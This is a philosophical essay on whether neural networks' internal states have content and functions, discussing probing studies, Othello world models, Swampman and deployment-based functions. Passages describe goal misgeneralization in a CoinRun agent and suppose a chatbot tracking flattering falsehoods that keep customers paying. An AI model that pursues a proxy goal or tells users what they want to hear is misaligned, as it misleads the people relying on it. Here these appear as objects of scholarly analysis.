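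### What the sentence means and what the state means

A model's sentences may be meaningful whatever its internal states represent. "Paris is the capital of France" already has a meaning in English, and it may keep that meaning when a model produces it. Grindrod argues that we should judge a model's outputs by theories of linguistic meaning, including Millikan's account of public language, and not by theories of mental content. On his view, a model can use words meaningfully even if it has no thoughts about what they refer to, because words depend on a language that already exists. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also begin with outputs in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories on which external facts help to fix the meaning of human words can apply to AI systems, once we remove the assumptions specific to people.

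*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the opposite conclusion. The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and the paper argues that the speaker's intention determines which one it refers to. When someone asks a New Yorker called Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, she understands that the question is about a neighbourhood and a university, thinks of a route and intends to describe it. The paper claims that a language model has no such intentions, and that any beliefs it might have are about correlations between tokens, because all of its training rewards it for predicting tokens.

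The last step needs more support. Fine-tuning often rewards whole answers for being correct, and Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out that even in pretraining, a system's goal is different from how it achieves that goal. The argument from intentions is stronger. If a model writes "I recommend Paris" and nothing in the conversation indicates France or Texas, it is unclear what would make the sentence about one city rather than the other. Grindrod could answer that English has a default use of the name, but a speaker can override that default by meaning the town in Texas.

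Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the two questions by deriving the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of its internal states. They note that a photocopy gets its meaning from whoever wrote the original, while a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before. On their view, users could misinterpret a model if its words did not express what its states represented. On Grindrod's view, a sentence has its ordinary English meaning regardless of what the states behind it represent. The difference would show in the Polish case. After the move to Kraków, a pretrained model's statement that Warsaw is the capital would be false as a sentence of English, although the state that produced it might be an accurate forecast of what people write.

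## Can experiments on a network show which of several functions a state has?

Experiments can exclude many accounts of what a state is for, but they can't always choose between accounts that agree about nearly everything a model does in training, as the rival accounts of the Paris pattern do. Researchers can read every activation in a network, change any of them, study copies saved earlier in training, and train the network again on different data. But if two properties always occurred together in training, the training history gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and no experiment on the finished network can change that.

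### Two inputs that never differ

Suppose the earlier network with two weights, whose output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is now trained on data in which both inputs always equal the target, which is 1 or −1. The target might be whether a berry is edible, *x*₁ whether it is red and *x*₂ whether it is round. The edible berries in training are then all red and round, and the others are neither.

Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at zero, each moves to 0.10, then 0.18, then 0.244, and so on towards 0.5. If we then test the network on a berry that is red but long (*x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = −1), the output is zero because the two properties have equal weight.

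If *w*₁ starts at 0.6 instead, the gap between the weights never closes, and they end at 0.8 and 0.2. The output for the long red berry is then 0.6, which is closer to edible than to inedible. The test has found a real difference between the two networks, but it comes from their starting weights, since training favoured redness no more than roundness in either of them.

A few examples in which the inputs differ would break the tie. Suppose they differ 2% of the time, and *x*₁ matches the target in those cases. The loss is then lowest when *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0. If the weights start at zero and each update averages over all the data, their sum comes within 1% of its final value after about 21 steps, but their difference takes about 1,150 steps to get that close, so the network handles the common cases almost perfectly long before training has separated the two properties.

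### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent, a network that controls the player, starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

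The agent might have been heading for the wall or just going right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The system's "critic", a component that estimates how much reward to expect, was trained on the same levels but had come to respond to something different. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible.

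These tests show what the agent was disposed to do, but they do not by themselves settle what the disposition was for, because a selected-effect function depends on why training kept the disposition. Training kept the disposition to go right because going right led to the coin, which brought the reward. Its function may be to reach the coin, in which case it fails when someone moves the coin. Or its function may be to reach the right-hand end, in which case it still succeeds. Similarly, when Fodor's frog snaps at a pellet, we learn what sets off its detector but not what the detector is for.

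Looking inside the agent can narrow the choice of functions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent in the same way and then trained a second network to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. A version that received the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that received only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and seemed to be responding to ledges.

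This suggests that the agent's activations carried no information about the coin, though they may have carried some that the second network failed to use. If they carried none, then no state of the agent represents the coin on either Dretske's or Neander's theory. The tendency to go right could still have the function of reaching the coin, since a part can have a function without representing anything, as a heart does.

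More varied training changes the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent ignored the coin far less often when just 2% of its training levels had coins in random places. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were. These results show how to produce an agent that pursues coins, but these agents have a different training history from the first one, so their success doesn't show what the first agent's tendency was for.

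### Reading the board from an Othello network

The best-studied attempt to find out what a network's internal states track uses networks trained on the game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of moves. Its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded one of the four opening moves from the training data, which removed a quarter of all possible games, the figure was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorized games.

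They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% on an untrained network, which is a useful baseline because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, misclassified at least 20% on the trained network.

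Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for probes for black, white and empty.

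Even a nearly perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the activations might contain just the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello and computes the board from them. Landau and Keren (2026) argue more generally in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlations cannot establish which of several contents a state has. They cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations.

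In language models, researchers can at least test for both sensitivity and specificity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The feature is therefore sensitive to the bridge, but so is any feature that responds to famous landmarks. It is also specific, because its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is mentioned or shown, which rules out landmarks in general. These tests don't show whether the feature tracks the bridge or what people say about it, since it would respond to false descriptions of the bridge as well as true ones.

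### Changing the board inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing it and checking how the network's output changes. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The average number of errors per board was 2.68 without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it.

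The method worked equally well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This partly answers the earlier objection that every fact about an Othello board is also a fact about the transcript. The later layers still produced moves that fit these boards, even though no legal transcript leads to them, so those layers evidently use something organized like a board.

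But the networks use the state to choose legal moves, so it might represent only which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a test based only on moves cannot distinguish them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its mistaken board often matched those on the real one. They also gave networks small new tasks, and the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the network they studied often computed the legal moves before it had computed the complete board.

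Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to a network that predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted fitted a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of systems. Like Hume's custom, the network may match the course of nature without representing the forces behind it. If so, accurate predictions are poor evidence that a system represents the causes of what it predicts.

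Another way to separate the board from the transcript is to change the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and variants of it. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped row change colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards. A direction that a probe found for one game could alter the network's board in another almost as well as that game's own direction. Another variant kept the rules but renamed every square. After a single rotation, the directions for the two sets of names were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

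The last result counts strongly against the view that these states are about particular tokens. The mixture of rules also makes a new kind of error possible. If a game follows the variant's rules but the network's state matches the standard board, the state is wrong about the discs, even though the network gets the moves right.

Networks trained on other data may not use a board at all. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports an earlier finding that a network trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another, although both openings led to the same board. In the network trained on random games, the paper's own probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke, but the paper leaves to future work whether the network uses this information.

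The evidence from chess is more negative. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks and played them against programs that chose legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. Against one network trained on 10 million random games, random moves succeeded in 67% of games, while moves chosen to make a probe misread the board succeeded in only 54%. If the network had relied on the board that the probe was reading, the moves that confused the probe should have provoked illegal replies more often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their networks. But their probes read the last layer, after which little computation remains, so the networks may still use a board in earlier layers.

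### Following a state through training

Even a successful intervention shows only what a state does now. To attribute a selected-effect function to the state, we also need to know what it did while training was preserving it. Stecher and colleagues' study of the life history of features gives a reason for caution, because what the features responded to was fixed long before they had most of their later effects.

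In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) intervened on six layers of each of seven language models, at eight points in training. Each time, they broke the activations into components, kept as few as they could while preserving a chosen target, and put the result back into the model to see how its predictions changed.

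The researchers had to keep a median of 73% of the components' total capacity to approximate the activations themselves, but only 6.6% to approximate the model's output, with a drop in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points. The smaller selection reproduced the original activations very poorly, hardly better than their average would have. Most of what a probe might find in these activations was therefore unnecessary for the predictions they tested.

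Despite its title, the study cannot show when a particular concept became useful, because Bernas and colleagues did not follow individual components from one snapshot to the next and set no threshold for counting something as sufficient. They also tested only one predicted token in each passage. In the three Pythia models, the selected components preserved the output less well later in training, while in one of the EuroBERT models they preserved it better, so the models had no common timetable even for whole layers.

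A more direct test of function would remove the same state from many training snapshots and measure how much the loss rises each time. That could show that the state was helping while training preserved it. But if the state tracked two properties that always occurred together, removing it would stop the network from using it to track either one, and we couldn't tell from the rise in loss which property had mattered.

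### Too many explanations

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual methods for explaining a network give only one explanation. They used small networks that compute simple logical functions, so that they could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm passed the causal tests for the same network.

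For example, we can work out "A or B but not both" in two ways. We can check that at least one is true and then that they are not both true, or we can check for A without B and then for B without A. The two methods always give the same answer, so only their intermediate steps could distinguish them, and someone has to decide which of a network's activations count as which step.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if we put no limits on how we match activations to the algorithm's steps. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the causal test perfectly for an algorithm that solves a grammatical task, though the models could not do the task.

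A complicated enough mapping can compute the information itself, as the Othello probe might have done. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore propose that a network contains a "world model" only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can extract it from the activations. They say the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. For example, a linear function can extract a rough map of some geographical facts from counts of which words occur together, so finding such a map inside a language model need not mean that the model learned it.

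These restrictions make the claims testable, but the results depend on which restriction is chosen. By the linear standard, the Othello network has an excellent record of "mine" and "yours" and a poor one of black and white, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Teleosemantics offers a less arbitrary restriction, based on how the later layers use the state, which researchers can study. This would exclude mappings that the network has no means of applying, but it would not rule out either of two contents that would make the same use equally successful.

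### Is there a state for truth?

Researchers would most like to find a state that marks statements as true, partly because it might show when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. But true statements are usually also widely believed and approved of, so a probe trained on facts about capitals and chemical elements may have detected any of these properties.

One method seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022. The probe gives each statement *s* a score *p*(*s*) between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the average of

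[*p*(*s*) − (1 − *p*(not-*s*))]² + min[*p*(*s*), *p*(not-*s*)]².

The first part of the loss is zero when the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of the two scores is zero. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one therefore has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that gives 1 to whichever statement in each pair most people believe and 0 to the other. The method cannot distinguish these probes, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

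Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed to transfer in very basic ways, just as the labelled probes had failed on negated sentences. But Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025) later reported better results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, where probes trained on simple statements could transfer well to negations, other logical combinations and question answering. They did not find a consistent direction for truth in every model, but more capable models had clearer ones.

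Success of this kind rules out crude alternatives, such as "true and without a negation", but not "widely believed", because the negation of a popular belief is usually unpopular. To rule that out, researchers need statements that are true but not widely believed, or the reverse.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Would a rater approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
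| Most of a tree's dry weight comes from the air. | Yes | Probably not | If the rater checks |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | No | Yes | Unless the rater checks |
| One cigarette a day is bad for your heart (said to a light smoker). | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

A researcher could train a probe on statements like the first and test it on the others. If the probe's scores followed the truth throughout, the state would track something closer to truth than to popularity or approval. She could then alter the state and see whether the model changed its answers or only its tone. But she has to label the statements using current expert opinion, so she could separate truth from expert opinion only on subjects where the experts later turned out to be wrong.

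Even a perfect result would not settle what the state's function is. Suppose the state follows the truth about trees and lightning, but no such cases occurred in training. Its behaviour would then be like the second berry network's preference for red, which resulted from how the network generalizes and which training did nothing to favour. If such cases did occur in training, and following the truth in them lowered the loss or earned approval, we would have a much better reason to say that the state's function is to follow the truth.

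### When every fact is known

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing evidence, which researchers could often collect. They can search the training data for cases in which two properties differed. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which biologists can seldom do with a species' history. Suppose they trained the CoinRun agent again with an invisible coin, leaving the reward where it was. If the new agent learned to run right in the same way, that would be good evidence that the coin's appearance had made no difference originally, and that training had not selected for responding to it.

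The berry example is different, because we already know everything about it. If we repeat the training with random noise in place of *x*₂, *w*₁ goes to 1, and if we replace *x*₁ instead, *w*₂ goes to 1. Either input would have been enough alone, and in the original training each contributed half. There is no further fact to discover about whether the output was for tracking redness or roundness. We could say it was for both, as Bergman might, or for neither in particular, but no experiment would decide between these descriptions.

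A complete history can also contain too many candidates. Going right took the agent to the coin, the coin brought a reward, and the reward strengthened the tendency to go right. Each of these effects helps to explain the next. To pick one as the function, we need a principle like Papineau's specific function or Neander's rule about means, and we have to defend that principle by argument. The same is true of a state that led to true answers, which matched the raters' beliefs and so earned approval. We could use training data in which the raters were sometimes wrong to test whether the truth made a difference apart from their beliefs. But where the raters were always right, both the truth and their beliefs helped to bring about the approval.

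Some properties would coincide in any possible training data. In any possible game of Othello, a disc that Black placed is black if and only if it has changed colour an even number of times since. A network might work out the disc's colour by counting changes or in some other way, and experiments might reveal which. But if the later layers use only the result, a state that means "this disc is black" would have succeeded on exactly the same occasions as one that means "this disc has changed colour an even number of times".

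## Can functions come from designers, users or present use instead of history?

No experiment could show whether the berry network's output was for tracking redness or roundness, because its training favoured both equally. But if someone now uses the network to pick out red berries, we might say that this is what it is for. Some philosophers derive functions from people's intentions in this way, and others from what a part can now do for an organism. Both approaches try to avoid an awkward consequence of selected-effect theories, that a thing with the wrong history has no function, however well it works. Intentions can also be more definite than a training history, though they do more to determine the function of a whole model than the functions of its parts.

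### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices. Davidson believed the replica would have no thoughts. It could not recognize his friends, for example, because it had never met them.

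Selected-effect theories, which give an accidental double's heart no function, also imply that Swampman has no beliefs. They imply that his brain states are neither true nor false, even though they are just like the ones that were Davidson's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this very hard to accept about someone whose friends would still find him witty and interesting.

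Millikan defends this conclusion in *On Swampkinds* (1996). She argues that sciences study "real kinds", groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by examining a few. Human beings are such a kind because they inherit copies of genes from a common pool, and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman belong to another kind because they have the same inner structure. But the only real kind that includes both Swampman and the rest of us is "physical object". Even words like "strong" and "slow" do not apply to him, since they compare a creature with others of its kind. Millikan remarks that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking.

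She also asks what could make one of Swampman's thoughts a thought about Davidson's wife. The answer can't just be whom he applies it to, because he may mistake her sister for her and never find out. We would have to consider what he would do in other situations and decide which of them count. For example, a woman in Australia might look just like Davidson's wife, and Swampman would greet her in the same way if they met. We can't rule this situation out as abnormal, because he has no past that could determine what is normal for him. This objection is serious for thoughts about particular people, but it is less convincing for simpler cases, such as thoughts about the wetness of the water he is standing in.

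Neander thought that we mistakenly attribute functions to Swampman's eyes out of habit. In nature, anything that looks so intricately organized for a purpose is the result of selection or design, so we don't notice that this explanation is missing in Swampman's case. A critic might accept this about eyes and still think that Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, so he has a state with content. The replies to this objection are also surprising. Neander replied that a being could be conscious without having any states with content, while Dretske held that consciousness itself depends partly on things outside the head.

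Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. There can't be water without H₂O, because water is H₂O, but people who knew no chemistry would naturally have thought otherwise. Similarly, if having a certain history is part of what content is, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, however easy he is to imagine.

Papineau used to dismiss the intuition too, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau agrees that it would clearly be wrong, and changes his defence. He now treats teleosemantics as a claim about the actual world, where the states that play the role of beliefs all have histories of selection. Plenty of actual Swamppeople would refute this claim, but merely possible ones do not, just as the chemistry of water is not refuted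 by the fact that someone dying of thirst would gladly drink a liquid that was just like water but had a different composition.

Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails. Being made of H₂O explains how water behaves, but a history of selection does not explain what a belief does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that history. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that history makes representation a single natural kind. He concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

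### Networks made by chance, and copied networks

Papineau's defence requires swamp cases to remain imaginary. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the objection does not need a fictitious creature. Very small networks provide a simple example, because chance can easily produce a double of a trained one. The network that learned to pass on *x*₁ and ignore noise works well when *w*₁ is close to 1 and *w*₂ is close to 0. If a computer instead picks each weight at random between −2 and 2, the probability that both land within 0.05 of these values is (0.1/4)², or 1 in 1,600. For a network with 1,000 weights that all had to be this precise, the probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰², so chance will never produce a double of a large language model.

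Training gave *w*₁ the function of passing on *x*₁, at least on the broader selected-effect theories. In the lucky network, the same weight does the same thing but has no function. If someone picks 1,600 random networks and keeps one because it works, however, that network has a very short history of selection. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* mostly accepts that Swampman's thoughts do not refer to anything, on the grounds that he could exist only by a thermodynamic miracle. The lucky network could exist without a miracle, but it is so simple that few people will mind if its states have no content.

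A chance-made double of a language model would matter more, if one could exist. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks a Swampman would have no settled content at first but could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The double could do the same if someone continued to train it. If its weights never changed, it could not acquire content by learning, even if it gave millions of people good answers.

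Copied networks are much more common. A company trains a model once and then runs copies of the weights on many computers. Matthen points out in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* that functions, on Millikan's theory, depend on the earlier items from which a thing was copied. Copying should therefore preserve whatever functions the original had, so a model copied this morning can have functions before anyone has used it.

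If a company compares five finished models and copies only the best, there are also real rivals and real copies, which the stricter theories require and training lacks. But useless parts are copied along with the rest, so this kind of selection reveals little about what any one part is for.

### What would help an organism now

Bence Nanay's modal theory defines functions without appeal to history. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help to keep him alive. A heart too weak to pump has the same function, so the theory allows for malfunction. Nanay applies the theory to the representations most directly involved in guiding action, and says that such a state represents that *p* if and only if carrying the information that *p* would contribute to the organism's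 fitness.

The frog would benefit if the state that makes it snap also carried the information that the fly was uninfected, or that a crow was overhead, so the rule, taken literally, implies that the state represents these things too. Nanay could exclude possibilities too far from how the frog actually works, but he would then need a principle for deciding how far is too far. This is much like the problem Millikan raised about Swampman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Artiga and Garson among the theory's critics.

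Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to an organism's goals, so a possible benefit is not enough. On his theory, a sensory state represents that *p* if its producer has the function of making it carry the information that *p*, and if the state can guide behaviour with respect to that fact. This excludes the frog's imaginary crow detector, because no state in a frog regularly detects crows.

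But a contribution is regular only within some population, and Piccinini allows this population to extend into the past. Swampman's heart has no population of its own. We could group it with human hearts because it resembles them, but Millikan would object that resemblance alone does not make Swampman human. So Piccinini's theory, though it relies far less on history than hers, may not give Swampman's organs functions either.

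Neither theory applies easily to a chatbot, which has no offspring and nothing to lose if its answers are wrong. If we treated staying in service as its survival, whatever keeps customers paying would be among its functions, and a state would represent flattering falsehoods as readily as facts if that was good for business. It seems better to ask how a part contributes to the goals of the people who use the model, but then the theory is no longer about the good of the system itself.

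### Unknown minerals in Roman concrete

Artefacts such as screwdrivers have functions, though they have no survival of their own. *Why functions are not special dispositions* describes an account on which a screwdriver is for driving screws because someone made it with a plan to use it that way. The function is then part of the plan, not a property inside the screwdriver. Philosophers disagree about whose plans matter. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes accounts based on designers' intentions from accounts based on users' goals and practices. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* reports critics' objection that designers' intentions do not adequately explain how an artefact acquires new functions, as when someone turns a shipping container into a house.

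An engineer who puts a spring in a clock knows what the spring is supposed to do, but nobody put the Paris pattern into a language model. It emerged in training. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that engineers' intentions don't give functions to the parts of opaque networks, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those parts do.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, replies that nobody needs such beliefs. It defines functions at two levels:

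- A system has the *deployment function* of doing *G* if people design, deploy or use it to do *G*.
- A part of the system has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to *G* by doing *F*.

The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and these structures made it do so. The paper concludes that the minerals' function was to form them. In the same way, a pattern in a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about Paris if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions, regardless of what the engineers know or how the model was trained.

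This is a good reply to Hurshman. We also say that an ingredient in a traditional medicine is there to reduce fever, even if the people who first used the medicine did not know which ingredient worked.

### Malfunction, misrepresentation and explanation

The paper proposes three tests for a theory of functions in AI. The theory has to allow for malfunction, allow for misrepresentation, and assign functions that are relevant to what researchers want to explain.

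Deployment functions are supposed to pass the first test because people expect the whole system to do something. A part that does not make its characteristic contribution is therefore malfunctioning, whereas on Cummins's theory it would just have a different causal role. But the definition gives a part the function of doing *F* only if it contributes by doing *F*, which a broken part does not do. Suppose an engineer accidentally rounds a weight to zero. To say that the weight is failing at its job, we have to know what it did before, or what the same weight does in undamaged copies. Appealing to these facts is reasonable, but it brings back some history, or at least a population. If someone broke the lucky network before anyone had used it, it would have no characteristic contribution to fall short of.

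Similarly, a part misrepresents if it has the deployment function of carrying information about *P* and fails to carry it. This is straightforward for a part that usually works. For example, a chatbot's state may help it identify the right city in thousands of conversations but lead it to the wrong one in another.

The paper's main argument against selected-effect functions is that they fail the third test. Researchers look inside models to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. They therefore mostly want to know how a part contributes to the tasks we now use the model for, and the part may have had a different role in training.

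This is true of many questions, but not all, so even researchers with entirely practical aims have a reason to care about history. Suppose a company uses the CoinRun agent to collect coins. Given that deployment function, the agent fails when it runs past a coin. But to understand why it runs past, and to predict when it will do so again, we need to know that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

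### When somebody else adopts the model

Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but the news has not yet spread. A travel company uses a language model to give its customers true answers, and some internal state leads the model to name Warsaw as the capital. A quizmaster then adopts the same model to predict what most contestants will say. The weights and the answer are unchanged, but the state that failed the travel company's customers now gives the quizmaster a correct prediction.

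On the deployment theory, the state can therefore acquire a new content because someone far away has found another use for it. If both people use the model at the same time, the state seems to have two contents, one false and one true. On a selected-effect theory, its content stays the same unless further training changes what the state is for.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau took a similar view of simple biological states. He thought their contents could differ depending on which system they were considered part of. A defender of deployment functions could likewise say that the state misrepresents the capital relative to the travel company's use and correctly represents popular opinion relative to the quizmaster's. That is no stranger than saying that a coin is money and also a tool for a man who has no screwdriver. The same claim would be much stranger about a human belief, because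 a woman's belief that Warsaw is the capital does not become true when a quizmaster starts using her to predict what other people will say.

A new use need not change the content. If a propagandist uses the model to invent believable lies about Poland, the model may still need a state that carries information about the real capital to avoid naming it, and that state can make the same contribution to lies as to truthful answers.

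There is also a risk of giving users too much authority. Ruyant considers someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. If use alone determined what a map represents, this would be a very bad map of Brussels, rather than a map of Lisbon that he is misusing. Ruyant prefers to rely on norms of appropriate use, which makers or established practices can set. The definition of deployment functions counts anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system, so it is hard to apply to a patient who asks a fiction-writing model to diagnose his rash. We could say that the model's states misrepresent his illness, or that he is using the wrong tool. Ruyant's norms would favour the second description, but they make it harder for an unusual new use to count.

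### Borrowed content

If a state has its content because of what people want from it, the content seems borrowed from them, but it can still be true or false. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* points out that a thermostat can display the true temperature without having any intentions, because people designed it to. The paper argues that a language model's sentences are true or false for the same reason, and that an accidental duplicate of the model would not be stating truths. The paper is about sentences, but the deployment theory applies the same kind of explanation to internal states.

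Content that comes from people's intentions cannot explain how human beliefs get their content, since intentions have content too. Intentions can still explain the contents of artificial systems without circularity, and Shea allows such systems to have functions that come from design. But history still matters. Papineau discusses an imaginary silicon implant that replaces a damaged part of the brain, and notes that it has a selectional history of a kind if it results from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have selectional histories themselves. Similarly, the deployment theory makes the chatbot's own training irrelevant, but if teleosemantics is right about people, the chatbot's contents still depend on the history of the people who use it.

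Borrowed content also cannot explain what a network does next. The travel company and the quizmaster get the same answer to the same question, so their different purposes don't affect the calculation. Borrowed content does explain why the answer was a success for one and a failure for the other. A historical theory has no advantage in explaining the network's behaviour, because the network's past has no separate influence on the calculation either. A double with the same weights would give the same answer whatever its history.

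History has the advantage of explaining why the network has the state at all. A user who adopts a finished model can't explain that, because the state already exists. But if a company keeps retraining its model on how well it serves customers, their use becomes part of the model's history, and theories based on history and on use may start to assign the state the same function.

### One state, four tasks

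The state that produces the answer "Warsaw" also shows how definite functions are on each theory. The table covers the period after the move but before the news has spread.

| Source of the function | What the answer has to match | Is "Warsaw" a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | What people go on to write | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on raters' approval | The facts, or what the raters believe | No if the facts, yes if their beliefs |
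| The travel company's use | The facts | No |
| The quizmaster's use | What most people believe | Yes |

Fine-tuning leaves two candidates for the network's function, matching the raters' beliefs and matching the facts, because the beliefs and the facts agreed throughout training. The travel company can rule out the first by wanting its customers to have the truth even when everyone is mistaken. Intentions can cover cases that have never occurred, so they can distinguish properties that always occurred together in training.

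That settles what the model as a whole is supposed to do, but the function of the internal state is less clear. The state helps the travel company by tracking the capital of Poland, and also by tracking which city most texts call the capital, since this is usually the same city. The definition of a part's function, doing *F* as a way of contributing to *G*, fits both. Roman concrete has the same problem, because the minerals help by forming plates, by stopping cracks and by keeping the harbour wall standing.

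A rule like Neander's about means could help. The travel company's model tracks the capital by tracking what texts say, not the other way round, so its state would represent the capital. The state in the quizmaster's model would represent what people believe, because the texts are evidence of that too. With such a rule, the deployment theory gives a more definite answer than the history of training does.

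A function that comes from people's intentions can be only as definite as those intentions. Many companies deploy a chatbot simply to help their customers. An internal state that tracks what customers want to hear might contribute to that goal as much as one that tracks the facts, and the company may never have decided which it would prefer when the two conflict.
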